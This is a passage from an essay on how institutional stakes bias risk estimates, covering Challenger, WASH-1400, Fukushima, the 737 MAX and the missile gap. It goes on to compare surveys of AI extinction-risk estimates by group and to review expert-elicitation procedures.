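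Part of the mistake came from treating a near miss as proof of safety, an error that people with nothing to gain also make. Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier shuttle flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

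NASA's managers could not have derived their estimate of 1 in 100,000 from the record of successful flights. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. If the true risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, 24 successes in a row would still happen 79 percent of the time, so the record was only weak evidence for 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 100.

NASA had the same interest in its flight software, yet Feynman judged the checking of that software to be of the highest quality. A separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error it found as serious even though nobody had been in danger. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests to save money.

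### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Opponents were challenging the safety of reactors, and a low estimate of the risk would have helped the commission answer them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulatory role, published the study in 1975. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

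Some people inside the Atomic Energy Commission had doubts about the Reactor Safety Study before it began. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety experts, as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier attempts to calculate accident probabilities had given wildly inconsistent answers.

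In 1977 the NRC asked a group with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review Rasmussen's study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called it a "conscientious and honest effort", but they could not tell whether its core-melt probability was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had raised the estimate by ignoring operators' ability to improvise during an accident and by using the cautious values that regulators prefer. The team had also lowered it by dealing poorly with *common cause failures*, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

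The group Harold Lewis chaired was certain that the ranges around the probabilities were much too narrow. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

According to an NRC summary of the review, the study's staff sometimes ignored or evaded critics' cogent comments, and the text was so unclear that outsiders struggled to follow a calculation from beginning to end. Lewis and colleagues also complained that the executive summary, the part the public and policy makers read most widely, understated the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty.

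The NRC then withdrew its support for the summary and declared, in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, that it no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of accident risk as reliable. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, but Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

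Overconfidence could explain the narrow ranges even if the stake had no influence, since people in every field make their ranges too narrow. The executive summary is harder to excuse, because Rasmussen's team described the uncertainties in the full study but gave them too little weight in the summary, which was written for the public.

It is still unclear whether the main estimate was too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a contractor's report based on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. The second conclusion is more believable because, unlike the first, it did not suit the industry. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison of the predictions with the operating record, cites another report from the same institute that found the error bounds "perhaps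 understated" but not necessarily by much.

American power reactors have had one core melt in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about one in five, so the record is consistent with his estimate and also with a risk several times higher.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water reached about 14 metres above sea level, while the reactor buildings stood on ground at 10 metres. The flood destroyed most of the emergency power supply, the cores of three reactors melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

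*The scale of the tsunami far exceeded all previously held expectations* (2012), by the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), lists the company's earlier estimates of how high a tsunami could be. Its engineers designed the plant in the 1960s for a wave of about 3 metres, the highest on record nearby. In 2002 they raised the figure to about 6 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. A trial calculation in 2006 suggested that a tsunami above 10 metres would come only once in 100,000 to a million years. In 2008 the engineers calculated that an earthquake like one that struck further north in 1896 would cause a 15.7-metre tsunami if it occurred off Fukushima. A model of a tsunami in the year 869 gave 9.2 metres.

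Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima* adds that in 2007 a TEPCO team estimated a 10 percent chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more within 50 years. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but if it reports the figure correctly, TEPCO's own staff expected a tsunami about once in 475 years that would reach the height the company had planned for. The figure is compatible with the 2006 estimate, which was for waves above 10 metres.

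TEPCO asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study whether the assumption behind the 15.7-metre wave figure was reasonable, and did not build defences against a wave of that height. TEPCO's chronology of its tsunami studies (TEPCO, 2011) records an explanation to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, in March 2011, the month of the disaster.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident and gave it the power to demand documents. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that TEPCO, the plant's operator, had opposed new safety rules because they would interrupt the running of its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. The nuclear regulator, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It told operators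 that they need not plan for a long loss of all electricity, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. The commission also found that power companies had improperly influenced the 2002 method for assessing tsunami risk, and that NISA had adopted it without checking whether it was valid.

TEPCO's defence is that almost nobody expected such an earthquake. No massive earthquake had ever occurred along that part of the sea trench, and the national disaster council and local governments did not plan for one, despite a government research body's warning that it could happen there. The 2011 earthquake also ruptured several regions at once, unlike the one assumed in the 15.7-metre estimate. This is a serious argument because the disaster council had no plant to protect, although it belonged to a government that was committed to nuclear power.

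Still, failing to predict the earthquake is different from failing to act on a calculation. TEPCO says it never treated the 2006 probability as the real frequency of such waves, because the method was still in development. The commissioners found that it used the results of "a biased calculation process" to argue that a large tsunami was improbable, and that it also argued that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to base safety measures on. If they are right, TEPCO trusted the method when it gave a low figure and doubted it when it might have required a sea wall. Either position is defensible on its own, but holding both looks like motivated reasoning.

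Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the commission's chairman, put less weight on money. He blamed deference to authority and loyalty to the group, and wrote that other Japanese people might well have done the same in those positions. A review from the International House of Japan (2026) quotes a 2014 US report that named the lack of a strong safety culture as an important factor. If these explanations are right, staff could have accepted a low estimate without wanting one.

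### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor sent false readings to flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing's staff had sorted each possible failure into a class by how bad its effects would be, rather than putting a single probability on such an accident. The class determines how rare the failure has to be. Under the usual scheme, a "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while the once-in-a-billion limit applies only to "catastrophic" ones. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major".

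In risk-model terms, Boeing's hazard classification of MCAS depended on one node, whether the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it in time. Boeing assumed that they would. It tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the plane's horizontal stabilizer the way MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure itself. In the real events, the sensor failure also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had several alarms to interpret at once. Boeing changed MCAS in March 2016, tested it again and kept the classification.

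The failure occurred on three flights. On the first, a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit worked out what was wrong, and the crew cut power to the stabilizer and landed safely. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft without knowing this and crashed. The third flight was the one that crashed in Ethiopia.

Some people at Boeing had seen signs of the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the committee's findings. It also reports that a Boeing employee raised concerns in 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them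 on to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

That employee was an "authorized representative", who worked for Boeing but was supposed to act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates part of aircraft certification to the manufacturer, as Congress required, and critics call this a conflict of interest, according to Good Morning America. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House committee, quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Boeing wanted to compete with Airbus's new A320neo while keeping costs down and staying on schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

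Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the NTSB gives a less damning account of the classification. Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance, and the company used them for all its models. An engineer with no stake in the MAX could therefore have put the failure in the same class. This cognitive explanation is weaker for the period after a test pilot needed ten seconds to respond, because Boeing then kept the assumption despite evidence against it.

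After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later. The estimate was alarming, so the fault lay in the decision to keep the plane flying and not in an estimate that someone had lowered. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA later declined to discuss the analysis with a National Academies panel that Congress had asked to examine its methods.

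### The missile gap

An institution can also gain from a high estimate. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence agencies tried to predict how many Soviet missiles would be able to reach America. They could not agree, and their joint estimate of August 1960 contained three forecasts for the middle of 1961. The Air Force expected about 200 missiles on launchers, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50.

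The Air Force ran America's bombers and long-range land-based missiles, so a higher estimate of the Soviet threat supported a larger Air Force budget. But the Army and Navy competed for the same money, so their lower estimate also served their interests.

Flights by U-2 spy planes had found little sign of deployed Soviet missiles. Air Force officers correctly replied that the planes had photographed only part of the country. American satellites began to return photographs in August 1960, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their joint estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. Historians now usually put the real number at four.

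The "missile gap" was an issue in the 1960 presidential election, which John F. Kennedy won after accusing the government of letting the Soviet Union get ahead. His administration learned during its first year that the United States was well ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The stake can explain only part of this error. The highest forecast was four times the lowest, but the lowest was still about twelve times the actual number. The CIA, which had no missile force to fund, overestimated by almost as much as the Air Force. Analysts in every agency reasoned from what Soviet factories could produce, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting about mass production, but the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. Averaging the three forecasts would still have given 133 missiles, because all the agencies made the same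 mistake.

### Cases that people remember because they went wrong

Inquiries usually follow disasters and seldom examine institutions that estimated a risk correctly, so these cases cannot show how often a stake distorts an estimate. Suppose 1,000 plant operators each report a 0.1 percent chance of disaster over the next decade. The figure is right for 900 of them, but the true chance for the other 100 is 5 percent. The expected number of disasters is 0.9 among the accurate operators and 5 among the others. About 85 percent of the expected disasters would therefore involve a badly understated risk, although only 10 percent of the operators understated it.

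Internal warnings raise the same difficulty. Investigators found worried engineers at NASA and Boeing, but large organisations probably have worried engineers most of the time, and nobody searches their files after a decade without an accident. A warning is evidence of a distorted estimate only if warnings are more common where the estimate is wrong. Investigators also know the outcome, which tends to make people overrate how predictable it was. The Diet's commissioners called the direct causes of the Fukushima accident foreseeable, while TEPCO called the tsunami unpredictable, and both were writing afterwards.

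Exaggerated risks are even less likely to be discovered. An accident may expose an understated risk, but when a predicted disaster never comes, people can credit the precautions. The missile gap is an exception because analysts could count launchers in satellite images. A collection of famous failures will therefore include many interested parties who understated a risk and few who overstated one, whatever the true proportions.

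Some estimates by people with a stake have also held up. The engineers who gave Feynman a figure of about 1 in 100 depended on the shuttle programme for their jobs. NASA flew 135 missions before it retired the shuttle in 2011 and lost two, or 1 in 68. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle. If they had had a 1 or 2 percent chance of doing so on each flight, as the independent engineer's figure might suggest, the chance of no such loss in 135 flights would have been only 26 or 7 percent. The manufacturer's 1 in 10,000 fits the record better, although 135 flights are too few to confirm a figure that low.

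The nearest thing to a fair comparison is the Onagawa plant, which the same tsunami hit. It was run by Tohoku Electric, another Japanese power company under the same regulator, and was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. In 2002 Tohoku Electric used the same civil engineers' method as TEPCO and estimated that a tsunami there could reach 13 to 14 metres. In 2011 the water rose to about 13 metres, and the reactors shut down safely. But Tohoku Electric had decades earlier built the plant almost 15 metres above the sea, so it could accept the high estimate without paying for new defences. At Fukushima, accepting the 15.7-metre estimate would have meant expensive work on a plant that was already running.

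## Do AI risk estimates differ by employer and outlook?

Feynman could compare NASA's managers with its engineers because both groups had estimated the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight. The nearest equivalent for AI is a handful of surveys and tournaments whose organisers asked many people the same question. The answers differ greatly between groups, but the organisers mostly grouped people by expertise and rarely by employer.

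### Forecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute paid them by reciprocal scoring on the long-run questions, and gave prizes for written explanations that helped others improve their forecasts.

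The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

The experts and the superforecasters differed in outlook as well as in knowledge. About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many of these experts may have held their view of AI before they had any stake in it.

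The superforecasters and the experts also disagreed about how powerful AI would become. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote that many of his colleagues saw recent progress as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He guessed that this explained about half of the gap between the two groups' estimates. In a separate survey, the superforecasters' median estimate was 0.225 percent, and it rose to 1 percent when the institute asked them to assume that AI as capable as people, or about as transformative, would arrive by 2070. The experts' estimate, which did not depend on that assumption, was still three times as high.

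Some participants complained afterwards that others had made little effort. A few had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent. Using medians reduces the effect of such answers, but it can't correct for participants who never looked at the arguments.

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The median superforecaster predicted that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, and the median expert predicted $65 million. GPT-4, released in March 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million, though that estimate is uncertain. Training costs therefore probably passed the superforecasters' figure within months and the experts' figure by the end of 2024.

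The experts forecast more accurately on that question, but early results tend to favour whoever expected faster progress. A forecast of slow progress can be proved wrong within a year, but nobody can show before 2100 that a 3 percent risk estimate was too high.

### The institute's current panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts repeatedly and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026 the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2030, compared with 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public.

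Superforecasters are no longer the sceptics, at least about the speed of AI progress. That doesn't settle the older disagreement about danger, since two people can expect the same system in the same year and disagree about what it will do.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's first results, writes that the heads of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, well ahead of the median expert on the panel. They raise money on that prediction, which gives them a motive to make it. The gap could also arise because they see systems that nobody outside has used, and because people who expected AI to develop slowly would be unlikely to found such a company.

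One LEAP result spread in a misleading form. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked panel members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23 percent. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but restored the original meaning after a critic objected, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. If every member were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

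None of these comparisons separates panel members who work for AI developers from those at universities or policy institutes.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group four times since 2016. It now writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published in one of six leading AI venues. The median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power comes from the 2023 round, which Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

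The next round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. About a quarter of respondents gave 25 percent or more.

In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and in academia both had medians of at least 5 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. If a company salary made people much less worried, one would expect a lower figure for industry. But the comparison is rough, because "industry" includes people such as data scientists at banks, who have no reason to defend OpenAI's safeguards, and because two medians of "at least 5 percent" could differ by a factor of two.

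The 2024 survey is unlikely to give a better view of staff at the leading developers. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks they are probably under-represented, because their companies publish less and less in the six venues.

### Is the survey slanted?

Critics suspect that AI Impacts' funding from supporters of effective altruism biases the survey towards alarm. Katja Grace replies in the FAQ that money for such work is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please funders. Much of the money raised for the survey went on $50 payments to respondents, intended to raise the response rate. She argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce it on purpose.

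This is a reasonable answer to the charge of shading for money, but not to the milder charge that people who already think extinction is an important subject will ask more questions about it and let that view affect the wording.

Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Only 15 percent of those invited took part in 2023, and about 10 percent in 2024. If researchers who would answer 5 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a third of those invited would hold that view, not half.

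Grace has several arguments against a bias of that size. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when asked about extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm, yet their median estimate was also 5 percent.

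Some biases would lower the figure. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply than others, and those who replied gave higher estimates.

Grace is defending her own survey, but her evidence makes it hard to believe that campaigners produced the 5 percent figure. It is less informative about people who stay away because they dislike the subject. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had not taken part, and two of the twelve who answered said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had ignored her invitation because she seldom answers requests for work from strangers. She thought that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply. She also objected that the survey leaves out the main AI ethics conferences.

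Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about the field's potential, since people tend to enter fields they think will succeed.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns survey respondents to different versions of a question, so any large difference between the groups' answers comes from the wording. In 2023, one group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent loss of power was 5 percent. Another group's median estimate of the chance that this happens because people cannot control AI was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, and a conflict of interest isn't needed to explain it.

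Answers about timing depend even more on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when all occupations could be automated, they gave 2098.

The most extreme case comes from members of the public surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute alongside its tournament. Those who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of human extinction. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

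Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5 percent mean something as small as one in a million. Someone who believed that and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, and researchers who have thought longer about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. As far as she knows, nobody has repeated the experiment. Still, many nodes in a risk model have parameters well below 1 percent, where people have the least practice, so an organiser could get very different values by changing the answer format.

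Wording cannot directly explain the gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, because both groups answered the same questions. But they may have reacted differently to the same background reading, which listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5 percent. The experts' estimates ended up close to 5 percent, while those of the superforecasters, who work with small probabilities more often, did not.

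The table shows how far the median moves with the group and the question.

| Who answered | When | Median | What they estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 0.38% | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 3% | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date |
| Published AI researchers | 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date |
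| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | 2025 or 2026 | Between 40% and 60% | Nearly the same, with the word "unimpeded" added |

The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) and shows the audience's answers before the event began. The report lists self-selection among the likely reasons for the difference, since people who attend an evening event about AI catastrophe are already worried about it. It also lists the wording and the passage of time.

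Familiarity with the arguments may also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. The difference was small in the AI Impacts survey. Neither result shows whether familiarity or concern came first, since reading about the danger could make people worry, and worried people probably read more about it.

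Estimates vary far more within each of these groups than the medians vary between them. In the 2023 survey, individual answers to the extinction question ranged from 0 to 100 percent, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. An organiser therefore can't predict much about a person's estimate from their group.

### The 272 experts

In the most detailed recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

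The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carry on as they are. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12 percent when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions.

These numbers are not comparable with estimates of extinction, because a catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or similarly large damage to something like democracy or privacy. Earlier tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030.

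Of the 272 experts, 227 stated what kind of organisation they worked for.

| Employer | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University | 102 | 45% |
| Other research organisation | 54 | 24% |
| Other company | 30 | 13% |
| Other organisation | 20 | 9% |
| Government | 12 | 5% |
| Leading AI developer | 9 | 4% |

Saeri and colleagues don't report ratings by employer, and the nine people from leading developers would be too few for a useful comparison. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. If the nine were as likely as the other experts to claim that expertise, about three of them rated that risk.

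The study addresses conflicts of interest by collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate, which Saeri and colleagues say limits the influence of individual interests. Anonymity should help someone like Ana answer candidly, but it won't correct for the bias of someone like Ben, who believes the number he gives, or for a bias that most of the panel shares.

If the panel is biased, its estimates are probably too high. Some experts volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried than experts in general. Specialists also rated each risk, and they may be particularly worried about their own subject. The 34 people who claimed expertise in environmental harm gave it a 12 percent chance of catastrophe even with precautions, while the specialists in AI systems that pursue their own goals gave that risk 9 percent.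 The environmental specialists may be right, but the two figures come from different groups of raters, even if some experts belonged to both.

### Do laboratory staff see it differently?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest to comparing leading developers with universities. It reports interviews with 25 researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and at universities such as Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth.

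The difference Field and colleagues report fits the expectation that developers' staff lean towards high estimates of capability, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they have seen more capable systems. The paper reports the direction of the difference but no probabilities, and 25 people are too few to measure its size.

Public statements from the leading companies are often more alarming than the typical researcher's answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures of about 10 to 25 percent that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned in interviews, and a figure below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. All four have had a great deal to gain from AI, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

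Statements by staff members have the same selection problem. In September 2026 the campaigning research group Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

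Palisade concedes that the group is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety team members are over-represented. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

### How much of the gap could be motivational?

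No study appears to have isolated the effect of motives on estimates of AI risk. Experiments and banking data from other fields give a rough idea of how much a stake in the outcome could shift an estimate. Students who played plaintiffs gave estimates almost twice as high as those who played defendants, and German banks reported default probabilities up to 29 percent lower when lower figures reduced the capital they had to hold.

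The 2022 experts' estimate was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. If motives moved the two groups apart by a factor of two, as in the lawsuit, a gap of about four times would remain. The bank figure gives nearly the same answer if it applies to both sides. If the experts' true belief was 29 percent below their stated 3 percent, and the superforecasters stated a figure 29 percent below their true belief, the corrected estimates would be 2.1 and 0.54 percent, again about four times apart. In both cases, motives would account for about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

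A third is a guess, and the true share could be close to zero. Superforecasters had no obvious financial interest in a low number, and different beliefs about how powerful AI will become might explain most of the disagreement. The share could also be larger than a third, because extinction is a vaguer question than a loan default, which makes motivated reasoning easier. A shared outlook is particularly hard to classify, since someone may go to effective altruism meetups because she is worried about AI, or become more worried because her friends there are.

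The AI Impacts survey shows no clear gap between the risk estimates of respondents in industry and academia, but similar medians don't prove that employment has no effect. An employee of an AI developer might overestimate both what AI can do and how well people will control it, and the two errors could cancel out in a single estimate of extinction risk. Researchers would see the errors only if they asked about capabilities and control separately, as in a risk model.

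Surveying the same experts repeatedly could get closer to an answer. If one of them joined an AI developer, the organisers could compare her estimates before and after the move, and check them against those of colleagues who stayed in their jobs. People choose when to change jobs, so the comparison would not be as clean as an experiment, but it would at least distinguish someone like Carl, who held his view before taking the job, from someone whose view changed afterwards.

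## Which elicitation procedures guard against motivated answers?

Surveys can show that groups of experts disagree, but only after any stake they have has affected their estimates. The organiser of an expert elicitation can intervene while experts are still working out their answers. Since the 1970s, analysts have developed several standard elicitation protocols, many of them for nuclear safety, but most of the steps are meant to correct errors such as overconfidence and anchoring. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt assumed that organisers could deal with the most obvious motivational biases by choosing experts carefully. That is harder with AI, because the people who know a model's safeguards best work for the company that built it.

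### An interview that begins with motives

The interview that Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein describe begins by addressing what the expert has at stake. The interviewer explains what the estimate is for, asks what the expert might gain or lose from different answers, and makes clear that a probability is not a promise. For example, a sales manager has less reason to forecast low if his boss will see a range of possible sales with a probability for each.

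The next two phases deal mainly with errors of thinking. The interviewer and the expert define the quantity so precisely that someone who could see the future could give the answer without asking what the question meant. The expert then talks through the evidence and imagines how very high or low values could come about, which should make them rely less on the first number that came to mind. A precise definition may also help when the expert has a stake in the answer, since vague questions leave more room for motivated reasoning.

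The interviewer asks for probabilities only after these steps, often using a wheel with a blue and an orange sector. The expert chooses between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the wheel stops on blue. The interviewer changes the size of the blue sector until the expert has no preference, and the blue share of the wheel is then the expert's probability. The interviewer plots the answers out of the expert's sight, so the expert can't adjust later answers to match earlier ones. In the last phase, the expert checks whether the resulting curve represents his or her beliefs.

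Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a similar test for a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The analyst offers the expert two imaginary bets with the same prize, one that the truth is above the median and one that it is below. An expert who believes her estimate should not care which bet she gets, but most experts strongly prefer one, and the analyst can then easily persuade them to move the median. To counter wishful thinking, the analyst offers a bet against the event the expert hopes for, and to counter undue caution, a bet on the event the expert fears.

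Hypothetical bets could help an expert who has talked herself into a number without examining it. They can't stop deliberate shading, because an expert who believes 0.3 and reports 0.15 can bet as if she believed 0.15 without losing anything. Real money would change that only if it outweighed her stake, which it seldom could for a shareholder. The opening talk has the same limit, since she can describe her shares frankly and still shade her estimate. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also listed hypothetical bets as untested.

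### Choosing a panel that disagrees

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had complained about its narrow ranges and about arguments that outsiders could not follow. In the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran a new study of severe accidents at five American plants, known as NUREG-1150. Peer reviewers strongly criticised its first elicitation, which used mainly in-house experts and the project's own staff. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 1991) describes how the team started again with about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, who gave roughly 1,000 probability distributions.

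*Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes a method whose principles include selecting experts to promote diversity of opinion, training them to avoid biases and documenting the results completely. The experts first met to exchange views on an issue, then studied it separately. They met again to discuss their approaches but not their numbers, and an interviewer then asked each expert individually for probabilities. The team displayed the results, and the experts discussed their disagreements and could revise their answers. The team then averaged the final answers without requiring agreement.

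Selecting experts who disagree addresses their stakes most directly, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. It works only if the organiser can tell which way people lean and find knowledgeable people on both sides. At the safeguards node of the invented example, nearly all the knowledgeable people may lean the same way. Keeping numbers out of the discussion prevents people from anchoring on a senior colleague's figure, but an expert who wants a low result can still promote a method that produces one.

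Peer reviewers received the second elicitation much better. Their approval is evidence that the procedure was more credible, but not that the estimates were more accurate, and severe reactor accidents are too rare to check the estimates against. The team had also changed the experts, training, interviews and documentation together, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The regulator still uses expert judgement, and *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) covers cases where data are sparse or the issue is too complex to model accurately.

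The NUREG-1150 interviewers also helped experts *decompose* their judgements, or split a hard question into easier ones. Decomposition could limit the effect of an expert's stake if different experts estimated different nodes and nobody saw the total. In the invented example, an expert who sets all four numbers can get the release approved by lowering each by 10 percent. An expert who sets only the safeguards node has to lower it by a third, which is harder to defend. If she can't see the total, she also doesn't know how much to lower her number, though she still knows that a lower one helps her employer.

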